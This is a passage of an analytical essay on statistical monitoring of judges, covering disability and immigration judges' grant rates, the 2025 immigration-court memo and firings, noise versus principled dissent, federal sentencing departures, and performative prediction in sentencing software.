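Turnover among judges accounts for the largest part of the fall in the allowance rate, about four percentage points. The agency hired few judges between 1999 and 2007 and then recruited many at once. Judges hired in 2008 allowed claims at a rate 3.4 points lower than the judges already there, and for those hired in 2015 the gap was 13.9 points. Retraining accounts for about two points of the fall, and changes in the hearing offices, such as fewer allowances without a hearing, account for up to two more.

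Focused reviews lowered the allowance rates of the judges who underwent them by an estimated 4.5 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly nine. The statistical model does not adjust for each judge's earlier rate, so regression to the mean may explain part of the drop. Only 3% of judges had had a focused review by 2015, so even if the estimate is exactly right, the direct effect on the national rate would be about 0.14 points out of 22 (3% of 4.5).

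Hoynes and colleagues found no sign that reviewing one judge made others in the same office stricter, even though by 2015 half of all judges worked in an office where someone had been reviewed. This is fairly good evidence against a strong deterrent effect within offices.

This is not evidence against a national effect. The study could not estimate the effect of the comparison software because every office received it at the same time, and every judge in the country could have read about the 2011 scandal. If all judges became more cautious at once, that change would be part of the 14 to 16 points that the reforms in the model do not explain. Nobody knows how much of the unexplained change came from fear, and some of it probably had nothing to do with monitoring.

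#### A lower average and a slightly narrower range

The median judge allowed 65% of claims in 2007 and 45% in 2015. The allowance rate fell by 18 points at the 25th percentile and 22 points at the 75th, so the gap narrowed by only four points. The reforms were supposed to make judges more consistent, but the main change was that nearly all of them became stricter.

The Inspector General found that the number of judges who allowed more than 70% of claims fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2023. Much of this decline follows from the drop in the average allowance rate from 67% to 57%. If judges' rates followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, about 42% of judges would be above 70% when the average was 67%, and about 19% when it was 57%. The group above 70% would shrink by more than half even though judges disagreed as much as before.

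After more than a decade of training, software and reviews, a claimant's chances could still depend heavily on the judge. Judges' allowance rates ranged from 9% to 100% in 2010 and from 6% to 95% in 2023. In one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%. The 2025 audit attributes these differences to judges' interpretation of evidence, local health care and other factors, and notes that the Appeals Council found the outliers' decisions generally accurate.

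#### What became of the outliers

The Inspector General also followed the 24 judges with the most extreme allowance rates in 2010. By 2016, nine had left the agency, one was on administrative leave, one had taken a job as an attorney, and seven had moved away from the extremes. Only six were still among the judges with the highest or lowest rates.

In one case the agency reviewed a judge's decisions twice and ordered training, and the judge's allowance rate fell from 96% to 76%. The reviews and training may have caused only part of the drop, because the national average fell by 12 points over the same period and a rate of 96% had little room to rise.

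Ten of the 24 judges had a focused review, and two of those ten were still at the extremes in 2016, compared with four of the 14 judges without a review. Most outliers disappeared from the list with or without a review, which makes it harder still to credit the reviews, though these groups are far too small to show that reviews made no difference.

New outliers took their place. Thirteen of the 24 most extreme judges in 2016 had joined the agency after the 2010 fiscal year, and nine of those 13 were among the 12 with the lowest allowance rates. None of the judges on the 2023 list had appeared on either earlier list. Monitoring did not eliminate extreme judges over this period, and a reformed agency that hires many new people at once may get outliers of a different kind.

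#### Quotas can also change decisions

Monitoring how many cases judges decide may affect which way they decide them. In 2007 the Social Security Administration's chief judge set a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year. The judges' union argued that this pushed judges to allow claims, because a denial that has to survive an appeal takes longer to write. Posner (2015), in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, accepted that judges who decided the most cases also allowed a higher share of claims, but rejected the challenge because the agency had not intended this effect. He added that the argument would have had merit if the agency had imposed the quota to raise the number of awards.

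A quota seems to have had the opposite effect in immigration courts. *How Trump's Quota Policy Transformed Immigration Judging* (Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues, 2024) found that the first Trump administration's quota led more judges to rule against immigrants. It is hard to predict which way pressure will move a judge without knowing which decision is quicker or which one superiors would prefer.

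### The 2025 memo on immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether people can stay in the United States, including people seeking asylum because they fear persecution at home. They work for the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review, and the attorney general can appoint and remove them. Their jobs are much less secure than those of disability judges.

In August 2025 the office's acting director, Sirce Owen, issued *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality* (Owen, 2025), a memo stating that nobody in the office may tell a judge how to decide a case in the first instance, and that it is improper to assess a judge's impartiality or performance from outcomes "in a vacuum". But the memo adds that outliers or "statistically improbable outcome metrics" may point to systematic bias or a failure to follow the law, and so may warrant "close examination and potential action".

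The memo says that the comparison should control for sample size and relevant features of a judge's docket. These are the right adjustments in principle, since a small sample or an unusual mix of cases can make an ordinary judge look like an outlier. But the memo gives no formula or threshold and does not list the relevant features, so a judge could not tell from it whether a grant rate of 30% was safe.

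Unlike the original Bellmon Review, the memo covers unusually strict judges as well as lenient ones. It also treats being an outlier as a reason for closer review, not as proof of misconduct. Supervisors who followed it carefully would read the judge's decisions before doing anything else, and a judge with good legal reasons would have a chance to explain them.

The memo then weakens the protection these adjustments give judges against misleading comparisons. It stresses that nothing in it limits the attorney general's power to remove judges, and quotes a Supreme Court ruling that the president must be able to remove officers "who have different views of policy". A judge could therefore pass every statistical test and still be removed for principled dissent.

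### Dismissals, resignations and the reasons given

The Trump administration fired nearly 100 immigration judges in 2025, according to *U.S. has a quarter fewer immigration judges* (Mathur and Bustillo, 2026). It started in February with judges in their two-year probationary period and had begun firing tenured judges by the end of the year. Dozens more retired or resigned. *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (TRAC, 2026), which uses the office's own records, counts 279 judges who resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, or 38% of those serving at the end of fiscal 2024. Under President Biden, an average of 5% left each year.

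The Justice Department says it is "restoring integrity" to the system. It told NPR that the Biden administration had forced the courts to implement "a de facto amnesty" for hundreds of thousands of people, and that the department was now following the law, completing cases on time and hiring talented lawyers. The courts had a backlog of almost four million cases. A new administration may also legitimately think that judges have been applying asylum law too generously, and the wide differences between judges suggest that some were too generous or too strict.

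Amiena Khan, who supervised 36 immigration judges in Manhattan until she lost her own job, said that each of the judges fired from her court had been meeting their obligations. Arwen Swink, a fired San Francisco judge, thinks the dismissals signaled to the remaining judges that they should not follow "the law or their conscience". Current and former judges in San Francisco said they had been instructed since early 2025 to grant asylum less often. Ana Partida retired from a San Diego court because she felt she was no longer free to decide cases according to her own reading of the law.

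Statistics may have played a part in the removal of Christopher Day, an army reserve lawyer serving as a temporary judge. He had granted asylum and other relief more often than the other military lawyers in the same role. The office's website later showed that he was no longer in his post, but Mathur and Bustillo do not report an official reason. If he was removed for his grant rate, that was a weak reason, because the department began its campaign for new judges only in November 2025, and a few months of cases rarely give a reliable rate.

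These accounts are consistent, but most come from people who lost or left their jobs. They also do not establish that the department used the memo to choose which judges to fire, and the firings began six months before Owen issued it.

### Separating the causes of the fall in asylum grants

In June 2026, immigration judges granted 5.5% of the asylum claims they decided, denied 94.1%, and granted another form of relief in the rest. TRAC, a research organization that collects government records, also looked at the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the 2021–2026 fiscal years. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021. These judges' denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points, with a median of 28.

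These are enormous changes, and it is tempting to treat them as the effect of fear. But at least five things may have contributed.

#### A decline that began under Biden

The grant rate fell from above 50% earlier in Biden's term to 32% at the end of it. At least 18 points of the roughly 45-point fall, or about 40% of the total, therefore came before any of the dismissals. The later fall was steeper in relative terms, because the rate dropped by more than four-fifths from 32%. The comparison of the 130 judges covers both periods, so it cannot show how much of their change happened after January 2025. TRAC's yearly figures for each judge could help to answer this.

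#### Dismissal and replacement

A court's grant rate falls when strict judges replace lenient ones, even if no individual judge becomes stricter. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026, only 322 (43%) had served before Trump returned to office. The department has advertised for "deportation judges", and the new judges it hired in Chicago granted asylum in 25 of 1,638 cases, according to Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen in *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court*.

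That is a rate of 1.5%, but it isn't comparable with TRAC's 5.5% because it includes cases that the judge declared abandoned, for example because the applicant did not come to court. One new Chicago judge granted 13 of 802 cases, or 1.6%. He granted 5.8% of the 225 cases that he either granted or denied, which is close to the national rate on TRAC's measure.

Replacement cannot explain why the 130 long-serving judges changed. The whole group's denial rate would have risen by about 25 points if the other quarter of them had stayed the same on average, and by somewhat less if some of that quarter became more lenient. But if the department was more likely to fire judges who refused to become stricter, the 130 who remained would show a larger change than judges in general, even if fear had influenced none of them.

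#### New precedents

Immigration judges must follow the published decisions of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the same office. Eva Saltzman, whom the department fired from the Chicago court in July 2026, told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that recent decisions had narrowed the grounds for asylum. She said that someone who clearly qualified three years earlier might no longer qualify, and that she had found herself deciding cases very differently "in accordance with the law".

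Her account is particularly useful because she had no obvious reason to defend the department. It shows that a judge can deny many more claims without giving up any belief or responding to any statistic. But one judge's experience isn't enough to establish how much of the overall fall came from new precedents, especially since other judges may have read the same decisions more strictly than they had to.

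#### Different cases

Applicants' nationalities, their access to lawyers and whether they are in detention all affect the outcome, and TRAC warns that such factors are beyond a judge's control. The mix of cases can change quickly when the government changes its policies. *Trump effectively ended asylum* (Romo, 2026) lists an asylum ban alongside the firings and the legal changes as causes of the collapse. TRAC's figures for the 130 judges compare raw denial rates, so a judge who received much weaker claims in 2026 would appear to have become stricter. A change in cases would have to be very large to raise a judge's denial rate by 33 points, but it could account for part of the increase.

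#### Fear of review or dismissal

The interviews make it plausible that some judges denied claims to protect themselves. The earlier effect of quotas also suggests that immigration judges respond to pressure from their superiors. But the memo, the dismissals and the new precedents all encouraged denials at about the same time. If a judge granted 40% of claims in 2021 and 10% in 2026, we cannot tell from the figures alone whether the judge was afraid, following new law, persuaded by it, or hearing weaker claims. We also cannot tell whether the 30-point drop removed mistaken grants or principled ones.

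Researchers could use the order of the dismissals to isolate the effect of fear. In early 2025 the department was firing probationary judges, while tenured judges still seemed fairly safe. Both groups had to follow the same precedents. If researchers compared probationary and tenured judges who could have received the same cases, as Auerbach and Sobel did for earlier years, a sharper fall among the probationary judges would suggest that they feared for their jobs. Researchers would also have to check whether new judges before 2025 had become stricter during their first two years, since judges may change with experience.

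The Supreme Court may provide another test, since Romo reports that it will soon consider whether some of the administration's changes deny people due process. If it reverses a rule that made asylum harder to get, judges who were only following that rule should start granting more of the affected claims. If the denial rate for those claims stays the same, the rule was probably not why judges were denying them.

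## Which departures are errors, which are dissent, and how dissent changes rules

Whether the fall in asylum grants was a correction or a loss depends on how many of the earlier grants were mistakes. Judges disagreed so much that many of their decisions, lenient or strict, look suspect. Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, compared 63 judges at two New York immigration courts. Between 2020 and November 2025, one judge granted 96.5% of asylum claims and another granted 3.9%. (These rates count other forms of relief as grants.)

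Access to lawyers does not seem to explain the differences. One judge granted 91.6% of claims and another 29%, although nearly all applicants before both judges had lawyers. Schuettler did not adjust the rates for other differences between cases. Auerbach and Sobel found much smaller disparities in earlier years when they compared only judges who could have received the same files. But the cases would have to differ enormously to account for a gap of 92.6 percentage points.

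### The argument against variation

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make the best-known case for consistency. They ask readers to imagine two judges in the same courthouse who give different sentences for the same crime, or one judge whose sentences depend on the time of day. Another of their examples, recounted in Prospect's *Signal failure*, is of two psychiatrists who independently assessed 426 hospital patients and agreed on the diagnosis only half the time. In a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein compared noisy decisions on disability benefits to a lottery.

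It is tempting to think that harsh and lenient mistakes cancel out. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Noise* explains why they don't. If two offenders should each get five years but one gets three and the other seven, the average is right and both sentences are wrong. The standard formula for average error reflects this:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, bias is zero and noise is two years, so the mean squared error is 4. If both offenders had received seven years, bias would be two years and noise zero, and the mean squared error would also be 4.

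The formula implies that a court can reduce its total error without knowing the right sentence. If the two dissenters are right in the court where eight judges give 36 months for a certain theft and two give 18, the mean squared error is 259. If all ten judges adopt the court's average of 32.4 months, the error falls to 207. It falls even though the majority was wrong, because eight judges move closer to the right sentence and only two move away from it.

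But this works only if the judges converge on the average. If all ten adopt the most common sentence of 36 months, the mean squared error rises to 324. So a court that uses its most common sentence as the reference norm can't rely on the formula to justify its alerts.

The formula also assumes that each case has one right answer. Kahneman and colleagues define noise as variability in judgments "that should be identical", so someone must first decide which ones those are. In *Noise*, a critical review of their book, Gahner complains that this makes the concept a catch-all. For example, the book treats countries' different responses to COVID-19 as clear evidence of noise. Some of the variation surely came from confusion, but governments may also have disagreed about how much schooling or liberty to give up to save lives. Edlin, a legal theorist, considers judges' individual values indispensable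 to their judgments.

The book distinguishes three kinds of noise. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher on average than others, pattern noise because judges respond differently to particular kinds of case, and occasion noise because the same judge would decide the same case differently on another day. Occasion noise is almost always error, since no judge would cite hot weather as a reason for a longer sentence. Principled dissent is stable, so it falls under level or pattern noise, but so do stable prejudices and misunderstandings of the law.

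Some of the variation in New York seems to be stable in this way. From 2019 to 2024, judges who had been prosecutors for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) granted an average of 60.6% of claims, while those who had represented immigrants granted 77.8%. Their earlier careers may have given them different values, or different knowledge of how applicants lie and how officials make mistakes.

An argument for consistency applies equally to unusually strict and unusually lenient judges. In New York, the judges fired on December 1, 2025 had granted an average of 85.5% of claims. Of the 18 judges who left the two courts that year, 12 had represented immigrants and three had been ICE prosecutors. Removing lenient judges can narrow the range of grant rates, but it also lowers the average, which may end up further from the correct rate.

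### Would less noise freeze values?

In *Noise*, Kahneman and colleagues recognize the danger that reducing noise could freeze values. Gahner lists seven objections to noise reduction that they discuss, and the fourth is that moral and political evolution requires noise. According to the SuperSummary study guide, they think noise can help societies embrace new values but still consider noise reduction invaluable.

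Their main reply is that such objections count against particular methods of reducing noise. According to aarongilly's reading notes, *Arguments in Favor of Noise*, simple algorithms do not adapt automatically when norms change, but averaging the views of a panel of judges lets decisions reflect new norms and is still less noisy than relying on one judge.

This reply is partly convincing. Suppose nine judges decide every theft together by averaging their preferred sentences. Eight favour 36 months and one favours 18, so each thief gets 34 months. The sentence falls by two months for each additional judge who comes to favour 18. If the judges sat alone, one thief in nine would get 18 months and the rest 36. The panel gives the dissenter some influence on every case and treats all the thieves alike.

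Under the panel, no thief in that court serves 18 months, so nobody can find out whether thieves who serve 18 months reoffend more often. Unlike a panel, deviation flags compare a draft with earlier decisions, so a new view can't influence the norm until judges act on it, and the flags discourage them from doing so.

In a conversation quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman allowed one exception to the case against noise, saying that it is very useful where there is a selection process, as in evolution. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but natural selection preserves the few that help. Courts have a similar selection process if appeal judges, legislators or a sentencing commission notice unusual decisions and adopt the good ones. Without such a process, variation mostly means that people in the same position get different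 treatment.

### Outliers whose decisions reviewers accepted

The gap between disability judges' allowance rates may be a weaker case for consistency than it looks. Of the 24 judges with the most extreme records in 2023, 12 allowed between 88% and 95% of claims and 12 allowed between 6% and 21%. But the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in September 2025 that the Appeals Council had found these judges' decisions generally accurate, agreeing with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed for most of them.

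Several facts weaken the finding. The Council reviewed between two and 159 decisions per judge, and a judge with two reviewed decisions can only have an agreement rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. It probably saw few of the lenient judges' allowances, because claimants do not appeal decisions that grant them benefits. Even an agreement rate of 70% means that three of every ten decisions reviewed had serious problems. Separate focused reviews of 12 of these judges identified incomplete records, findings that lacked substantial evidence, and evidence that the judge had not fully evaluated, though the auditors did not check whether the reviewers were right.

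Still, the report is good evidence that an extreme allowance rate is not enough to prove error. The Council asks whether substantial evidence supports the judge's decision and whether an error of law or abuse of discretion justifies changing it or sending it back, not whether it would have made the same decision.

Suppose a woman with severe back pain applies for benefits. Her own doctor writes that she can't sit for more than two hours a day, while a doctor who examined her for the agency thinks she could manage a desk job. Her scans don't show which doctor is right. One judge believes her doctor, who has treated her for years, and allows the claim. Another believes the agency's doctor, whose tests were more thorough, and denies it. A reasonable person could accept the evidence for either decision, so the Council could uphold either. The auditors interviewed 27 hearing-office employees,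 and 12 said that judges can interpret the same evidence differently and reach different conclusions.

This can't excuse gaps of any size, however. The two judges in the same office allowed 91% and 21% of claims. If they heard similar claims and made no legal mistakes, the law must have permitted either answer in at least 70% of them, the difference between the two rates. The same calculation gives 89% for the national extremes of 95% and 6%, and almost 93% for the New York asylum judges. It is hard to believe that the law permits either answer in nine claims out of ten, so part of these gaps must come from differences between the cases or undetected errors, and probably both.

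Kahneman and colleagues could accept that most of the outliers' decisions were lawful and still object to the result. The woman with back pain loses her income because her file went to one judge rather than another, which is a lottery for her even if the law permitted both decisions.

### How many flags would fall on dissent?

Suppose a court's judges make 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are principled dissent (these figures are invented). The software flags 60% of the dissents, because they tend to lie far from the norm, and 5% of the other 970 decisions. That produces 18 flags on dissent and about 48 or 49 on everything else, so about 27% of the flags fall on dissent. The general formula is

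share of flags on dissent = df / (df + (1 − d)g)

where d is the proportion of decisions that are dissent, f the proportion of dissents that the software flags, and g the proportion of other decisions that it flags.

In this example, a dissent is 12 times as likely as another decision to trigger a flag, but nearly three-quarters of flags are for decisions that aren't dissents. A superior who reviews the flags will mostly see slips, unusual facts and judges having a bad day, and after fifty flags may well expect the next explanation to be an excuse.

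Suppose better software flags only 2% of the other decisions because it recognizes more of the ordinary facts that explain unusual sentences. It still flags 18 dissents, but only about 19 other decisions, so dissent accounts for 48% of the flags. If it flagged 10% of the other decisions, the share would be 16%. With better software, then, the judge could have a serious reason for departing from the norm in nearly half the flagged cases. This would be good if superiors used the time saved to read those reasons carefully, but dangerous if they concluded that such accurate software must be right about the sentence too.

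### Separating dissent from noise

A court that wanted to protect dissent could start by checking whether the judge stated a reason for a departure. A judge who explains that a remorseful first offender would lose a job if given a long sentence gives colleagues something to assess. But judges can invent a respectable reason after choosing a sentence on instinct, and official forms may record very little of a good reason.

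US federal judges, who have to give reasons for sentencing outside official guidelines, illustrate the problem. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, complained in 2003 that judges often recorded only a general category such as "plea agreement". Figures in its *Final Report on the Impact of United States v. Booker* (2006) suggest that the problem continued. In the year after January 2005, judges gave 8,189 sentences below the guideline range without the government's support. About 27% of these fell into a leftover category for cases with no stated reason or a reason that the guidelines manual did not specifically identify. A judge who gave a new moral argument could therefore be counted with one who gave no reason.

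Consistency across cases is harder to fake. If a judge has taken a year off the sentence in nine of the last ten cases with a remorseful first offender, the next such reduction probably isn't a whim. But a judge who disbelieves every applicant from a certain country is also consistent. A thoughtful judge who changes position mid-career may look erratic, and the most unusual cases have no close parallels in anyone's record.

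An appeal lets judges from outside the original court review a departure, but many departures are never appealed. The Commission cites research finding that after *Koon v. United States*, a 1996 Supreme Court decision that made departures harder to overturn, the government rarely appealed lenient departures but usually won when it did. Many departures may therefore have survived only because nobody challenged them.

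An appeal court also applies the law as it stands, so it tends to reject departures that anticipate a later rule. In 1854 Abram Smith, a justice of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, held that the Fugitive Slave Act was unconstitutional and freed an abolitionist editor whom federal officials had arrested for helping a fugitive slave escape. The US Supreme Court unanimously overruled the Wisconsin court in 1859, but few people today would call Smith's decision noise.

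Even so, the tests are useful in combination. A judge who wrote down a reason at the time and has acted on it before is probably dissenting, whether or not the decision is overturned on appeal. But a court can't use these tests to determine whether the dissent is wise.

### How sentencing guidelines learned from departures

Federal sentencing shows how departures can change rules and how monitoring, in this case through paperwork and statistics rather than AI, can interfere with that process. Federal judges used to be able to choose almost any sentence within broad statutory limits. Congress thought this produced unjustifiably different sentences for similar crimes, so in 1984 it created the Sentencing Commission to write guidelines, which took effect in 1987.

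The guidelines gave judges a narrow range for each combination of offence and criminal record. The top of a range could normally exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever was greater. Judges had to sentence within the range unless they found an important circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered, and they had to explain any departure.

These explanations were supposed to improve the guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2003 Report to the Congress* (2003) calls departures "important feedback". If many judges depart for the same reason in the same kind of case, the guideline probably leaves out something that matters. The Commission decides which departures to copy, and this is the selection process Kahneman had in mind.

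The Commission had a growing number of departures to learn from. Excluding reductions for defendants who helped prosecutors, the downward departure rate rose from 5.8% in 1991 to 18.1% in 2001. But the Commission estimated that the government had initiated about 40% of the 2001 departures, so not all of them were dissent by judges. It believed that a substantial share of the government's departures came from districts on the border with Mexico, where prosecutors offered shorter sentences in exchange for quick guilty pleas to cope with large numbers of immigration cases. Without the government's departures, the 2001 rate was about 10.9%.

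In response to departures, the Commission extensively revised the guidelines for people who re-enter the country illegally after deportation, but it also banned departures for defendants who had reformed after an earlier sentencing. Departures showed the Commission where judges disagreed with the guidelines, but it could still decide that the judges were wrong.

#### The Feeney Amendment

In April 2003 Congress decided that judges were departing from the sentencing guidelines too often, and it passed the Feeney Amendment as part of the PROTECT Act, a child protection law. The Congressional Research Service's *A Sketch of the PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* gives the argument for the amendment, which was that since the 1996 decision, judges who disliked the guidelines had found it easy to avoid them and the government had found it difficult to appeal.

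The amendment made it easier for appeal courts to overturn departures and told the Commission to reduce their number substantially. It also required each district's chief judge to make sure that the Commission received the sentencing documents, including the sentencing judge's reasons, within 30 days. Congress's judiciary committees could see these reports. Allenbaugh (2003), in *The PROTECT Act's Sentencing Provisions, And the Attorney General's Controversial Memo*, describes how Attorney General John Ashcroft went further by telling prosecutors to report, within 14 days, departures made over their objections.

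This resembles a system of deviation flags run by people instead of software. A judge who departed over a prosecutor's objection knew that officials in Washington would hear about it within weeks. Federal judges have life tenure, so the reports could not get them fired, but they could still lead to an appeal or unwelcome attention from Congress.

Some judges nevertheless continued to depart openly. In *United States v. VanLeer* (2003), a federal district judge in Utah gave a reduced sentence to a convicted felon who had illegally possessed a gun while getting rid of it. The judge rejected the view that Congress had essentially ended judges' power to sentence below the guidelines.

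Overall, though, departures fell. In the seven months before the Act, 90.6% of sentences were within the guideline range or below it with the government's support. Afterwards 93.7% were, so the share of all other sentences fell by a third, from 9.4% to 6.3%. Downward departures without the government's support settled at about 5% in fiscal 2004, their lowest level since the early 1990s.

Reporting does not account for this whole decline. Departures had begun to fall before the Act, and Congress changed the legal rules at the same time as the reporting requirements. Some changes also took months to apply, because courts could not use harsher rules for crimes committed before those rules took effect. The Commission concluded that the Act's effect was difficult to quantify.

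The median reduction in the remaining departures stayed at 12 months but fell from 40% to 35% of the guideline minimum. If judges had mainly wanted to avoid the trouble of a report, they should have given up small departures first, since a two-month reduction is hardly worth that trouble, and the median should have risen. The lack of a rise suggests that stricter law mattered, or that judges expected more trouble over large departures than small ones. A change in the kinds of cases could also explain it.

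In October 2003 the Commission followed Congress's instructions and narrowed the permitted reasons for departing. It banned departures for gambling addiction and restricted those based on family responsibilities. A judge who thought a single parent should serve less time now had less room to impose a shorter sentence, even with a careful explanation.

The same Act turned another departure into an official rule. Prosecutors in busy districts had created their quick-plea programmes largely ad hoc, and Congress told the Commission to authorize reductions of up to four offence levels under programmes that the attorney general approved. The Act restricted judges' departures, however, which suggests that whether a departure changes the rules may depend less on its merits than on how much influence the people making it have with Congress.

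#### What happened when the pressure eased

In January 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that mandatory sentencing guidelines violated defendants' right to a jury trial, and made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range, but they could sentence outside it more freely. Over the next year, 12.5% of sentences fell below the range without the government's support. The Commission noted that the rates changed more suddenly than after any earlier legal change under the guidelines.

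The speed of the change suggests that many judges had long wanted to give lower sentences. Nearly 20 years of mandatory guidelines had restrained their decisions without changing their views. The share of sentences above the range also doubled, to 1.6%, so some judges had wanted to be harsher. But most sentences stayed within the range and the typical reduction hardly changed, so the freedom to depart did not bring back anything like the old system.

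Greater discretion may have brought back some of the old unfairness. The Commission found that after *Booker*, Black defendants received sentences 4.9% longer than those of white defendants, adjusting for the factors it could measure. It had found no such gap in the period after the PROTECT Act, when departures were rarest. Ulmer and Light (2011) recount that the Commission's 2010 report found a further increase in racial disparity. The adjustments leave out factors such as violent criminal history, and the gap had also appeared in some periods before *Booker*, so greater discretion is not the only possible cause. The disparity is still a serious point in favour of consistency, because a judge who is free to show mercy for a good reason is also free to show more of it to people of one race.

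#### Crack cocaine

Under a 1986 law, selling five grams of crack cocaine brought the same five-year minimum sentence as selling 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the sentencing guidelines used the same 100-to-1 ratio. Most people sentenced for crack offences were Black.

Derrick Kimbrough faced a guideline range of 19 to 22½ years for gun offences and drug offences involving crack and powder cocaine. If all his cocaine had been powder, the range would have been roughly eight to nine years. The trial judge thought the crack guidelines produced an unjust result and gave him 15 years, the lowest sentence the statutes allowed. An appeal court overturned the sentence because the judge had based it on disagreement with the crack policy. In December 2007 the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court and ruled that judges could consider the unfairness of punishing crack offences more harshly than powder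 offences.

Congress then cut the ratio to about 18 to 1 in 2010, and in 2018 it let people serving sentences under the old ratio apply for reductions. This was partly a case of dissent becoming law. Once the Court had accepted the trial judge's reasoning, other judges could openly act on the same objection.

But departures were not the main source of the objection. The Commission had been telling Congress since 1995 that the ratio was too high, and it lowered the crack guidelines itself in November 2007, a month before the Court's ruling. Its 2006 report found that judges did not often cite the disparity when they gave lower sentences in crack cases. Judges' departures probably added to the pressure for reform, alongside the Commission's research and years of campaigning, but it would be hard to show that the law would have stayed the same without the departures.

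### Dissent by people with the power to decide

When judges put a minority view into practice, they are doing what the legal scholar Heather Gerken calls "dissenting by deciding". A minority in the country as a whole may be a majority on a city council, a school board or a jury, where it can decide according to its own views. *Dissenting by deciding* observes that we usually expect dissenters either to compromise with the majority or to state their views freely without being able to act on them.

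Gerken's example is San Francisco, which married same-sex couples for several weeks in 2004 until a court stopped it. City officials knew that most Californians disagreed with them. The weddings let people see the policy in practice, which an editorial making the same argument could not have done. The state's highest court declared the marriages void that summer. In 2008, in litigation that grew out of the dispute, it ruled that same-sex couples had a right to marry.

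Gerken writes about groups, but the idea also fits a judge who sits alone or leads a small court. In 1898 Paul Magnaud, presiding over a court in the French town of Château-Thierry, heard the case of Louise Ménard, a young mother who had stolen a loaf of bread after her family had not eaten for a day and a half. The court acquitted her, reasoning that a decent society should not let a mother go without bread through no fault of her own, and that hunger can take away a person's free will. The politician Georges Clemenceau praised Magnaud as "the good judge".

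The appeal court upheld the acquittal but did not adopt Magnaud's reasoning. France's highest criminal court accepted a defence of necessity in 1958, and the new penal code that took effect in 1994 included one. Magnaud did not bring this about alone, but his decision gave lawyers a concrete case to argue about. Admirers saw principle in his judgments, but the jurist François Gény criticized them as sentimental and lacking in legal method.

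Flagging Magnaud's draft as a deviation would have been statistically correct, since courts normally convicted people who stole bread. But if a superior had then told him to bring the judgment into line with similar cases, there would have been no acquittal for Clemenceau to praise or Gény to criticize.

### Departures that people now condemn

Magnaud is famous partly because the law later moved in his direction. Most unusual judgments that led nowhere have been forgotten, and some of the remembered ones do not help the case for dissent. Gerken's own examples include school boards that require the teaching of creationism and juries that acquit defendants because they think the law is too harsh. All-white juries in the American South used the same power to acquit white men who had killed Black people.

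Judges can also use lawful discretion badly for reasons they sincerely hold. In 1977 Archie Simonson, a judge in Madison, Wisconsin, let a 15-year-old boy who had taken part in a rape stay at home under supervision. Simonson suggested that the boy had reacted normally to a sexually permissive society and to women's revealing clothes. He stated his reason in open court and would presumably have applied it in similar cases, so his decision counts as principled dissent by the definition used here. Voters removed him from office the same year.

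The definition doesn't depend on whether dissenters are right, because nobody can reliably tell at the time. Protecting Magnaud's kind of dissent means accepting some of Simonson's kind, then relying on appeals, voters and legislators to reject it. The people this harms, such as the girl in Simonson's case, never agreed to the risk. A court may reasonably decide to tolerate less variation where a mistake could seriously harm a victim or a defendant.

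### Judges who conformed without monitoring

Judges also suppress their moral views for many reasons besides monitoring. In *Justice Accused* (1975), the legal scholar Robert Cover studied American judges before the Civil War who opposed slavery but enforced the laws that protected it. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, disliked slavery and had ruled against it when he thought the law allowed him to. Yet in 1851 he refused to release Thomas Sims, a young man who had escaped from slavery in Georgia, and federal officials sent Sims back.

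No one compared Shaw's rulings with a statistical norm. Cover argues that judges like him dealt with the conflict between law and conscience by stressing how much depended on following the rules, describing their task as more mechanical than it was, and assigning responsibility to the people who had written the law. An alert would let a modern judge also assign responsibility to the software or to the colleagues whose decisions it learned from.

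John McLean, a justice of the US Supreme Court, shows the difference between arguing against the law and deciding against it. At a trial in Ohio in the 1840s, his jury instructions helped a slave owner win damages from a farmer who had helped fugitives. In 1857 he dissented in the *Dred Scott* case, in which the majority held that Black Americans could not be citizens. His dissent put his objections on record but did not free Scott. He had been much more cautious in Ohio, where his own rulings could have helped the farmer.

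These cases are an imperfect parallel to monitored sentencing because the antislavery judges often faced law they considered binding, while a judge who gives 18 months instead of 36 may be well within the law. The cases still suggest that a court could switch off every alert and get very little dissent. Monitoring would have made no difference to Shaw in 1851, since he already gave the expected answer. It would have mattered to someone like Smith in Wisconsin, but few judges were like him even without monitoring.

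## What happens when the norm is recalculated from monitored decisions

If, after an alert, a judge raises a planned eighteen-month sentence for theft to three years, the court's database records one more three-year sentence. If the software later recalculates its norm from that database, the first judge's change will help keep the norm in place for the next judge who considers eighteen months.

### Predictions that change what they predict

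Computer scientists call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such predictions. In one example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on recent loans, the data seem to confirm a prediction that was partly self-fulfilling.

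Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that result from its use produces the same model. They show that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to the model. For software that predicts an average sentence by minimizing squared errors, the condition is that a one-month change in the norm changes sentences by less than a month. The earlier conformity formula always meets this condition, because with a pressure to conform of λ, a one-month change in the norm changes sentences by λ/(1 + λ) months, or 0.8 months at λ = 4.

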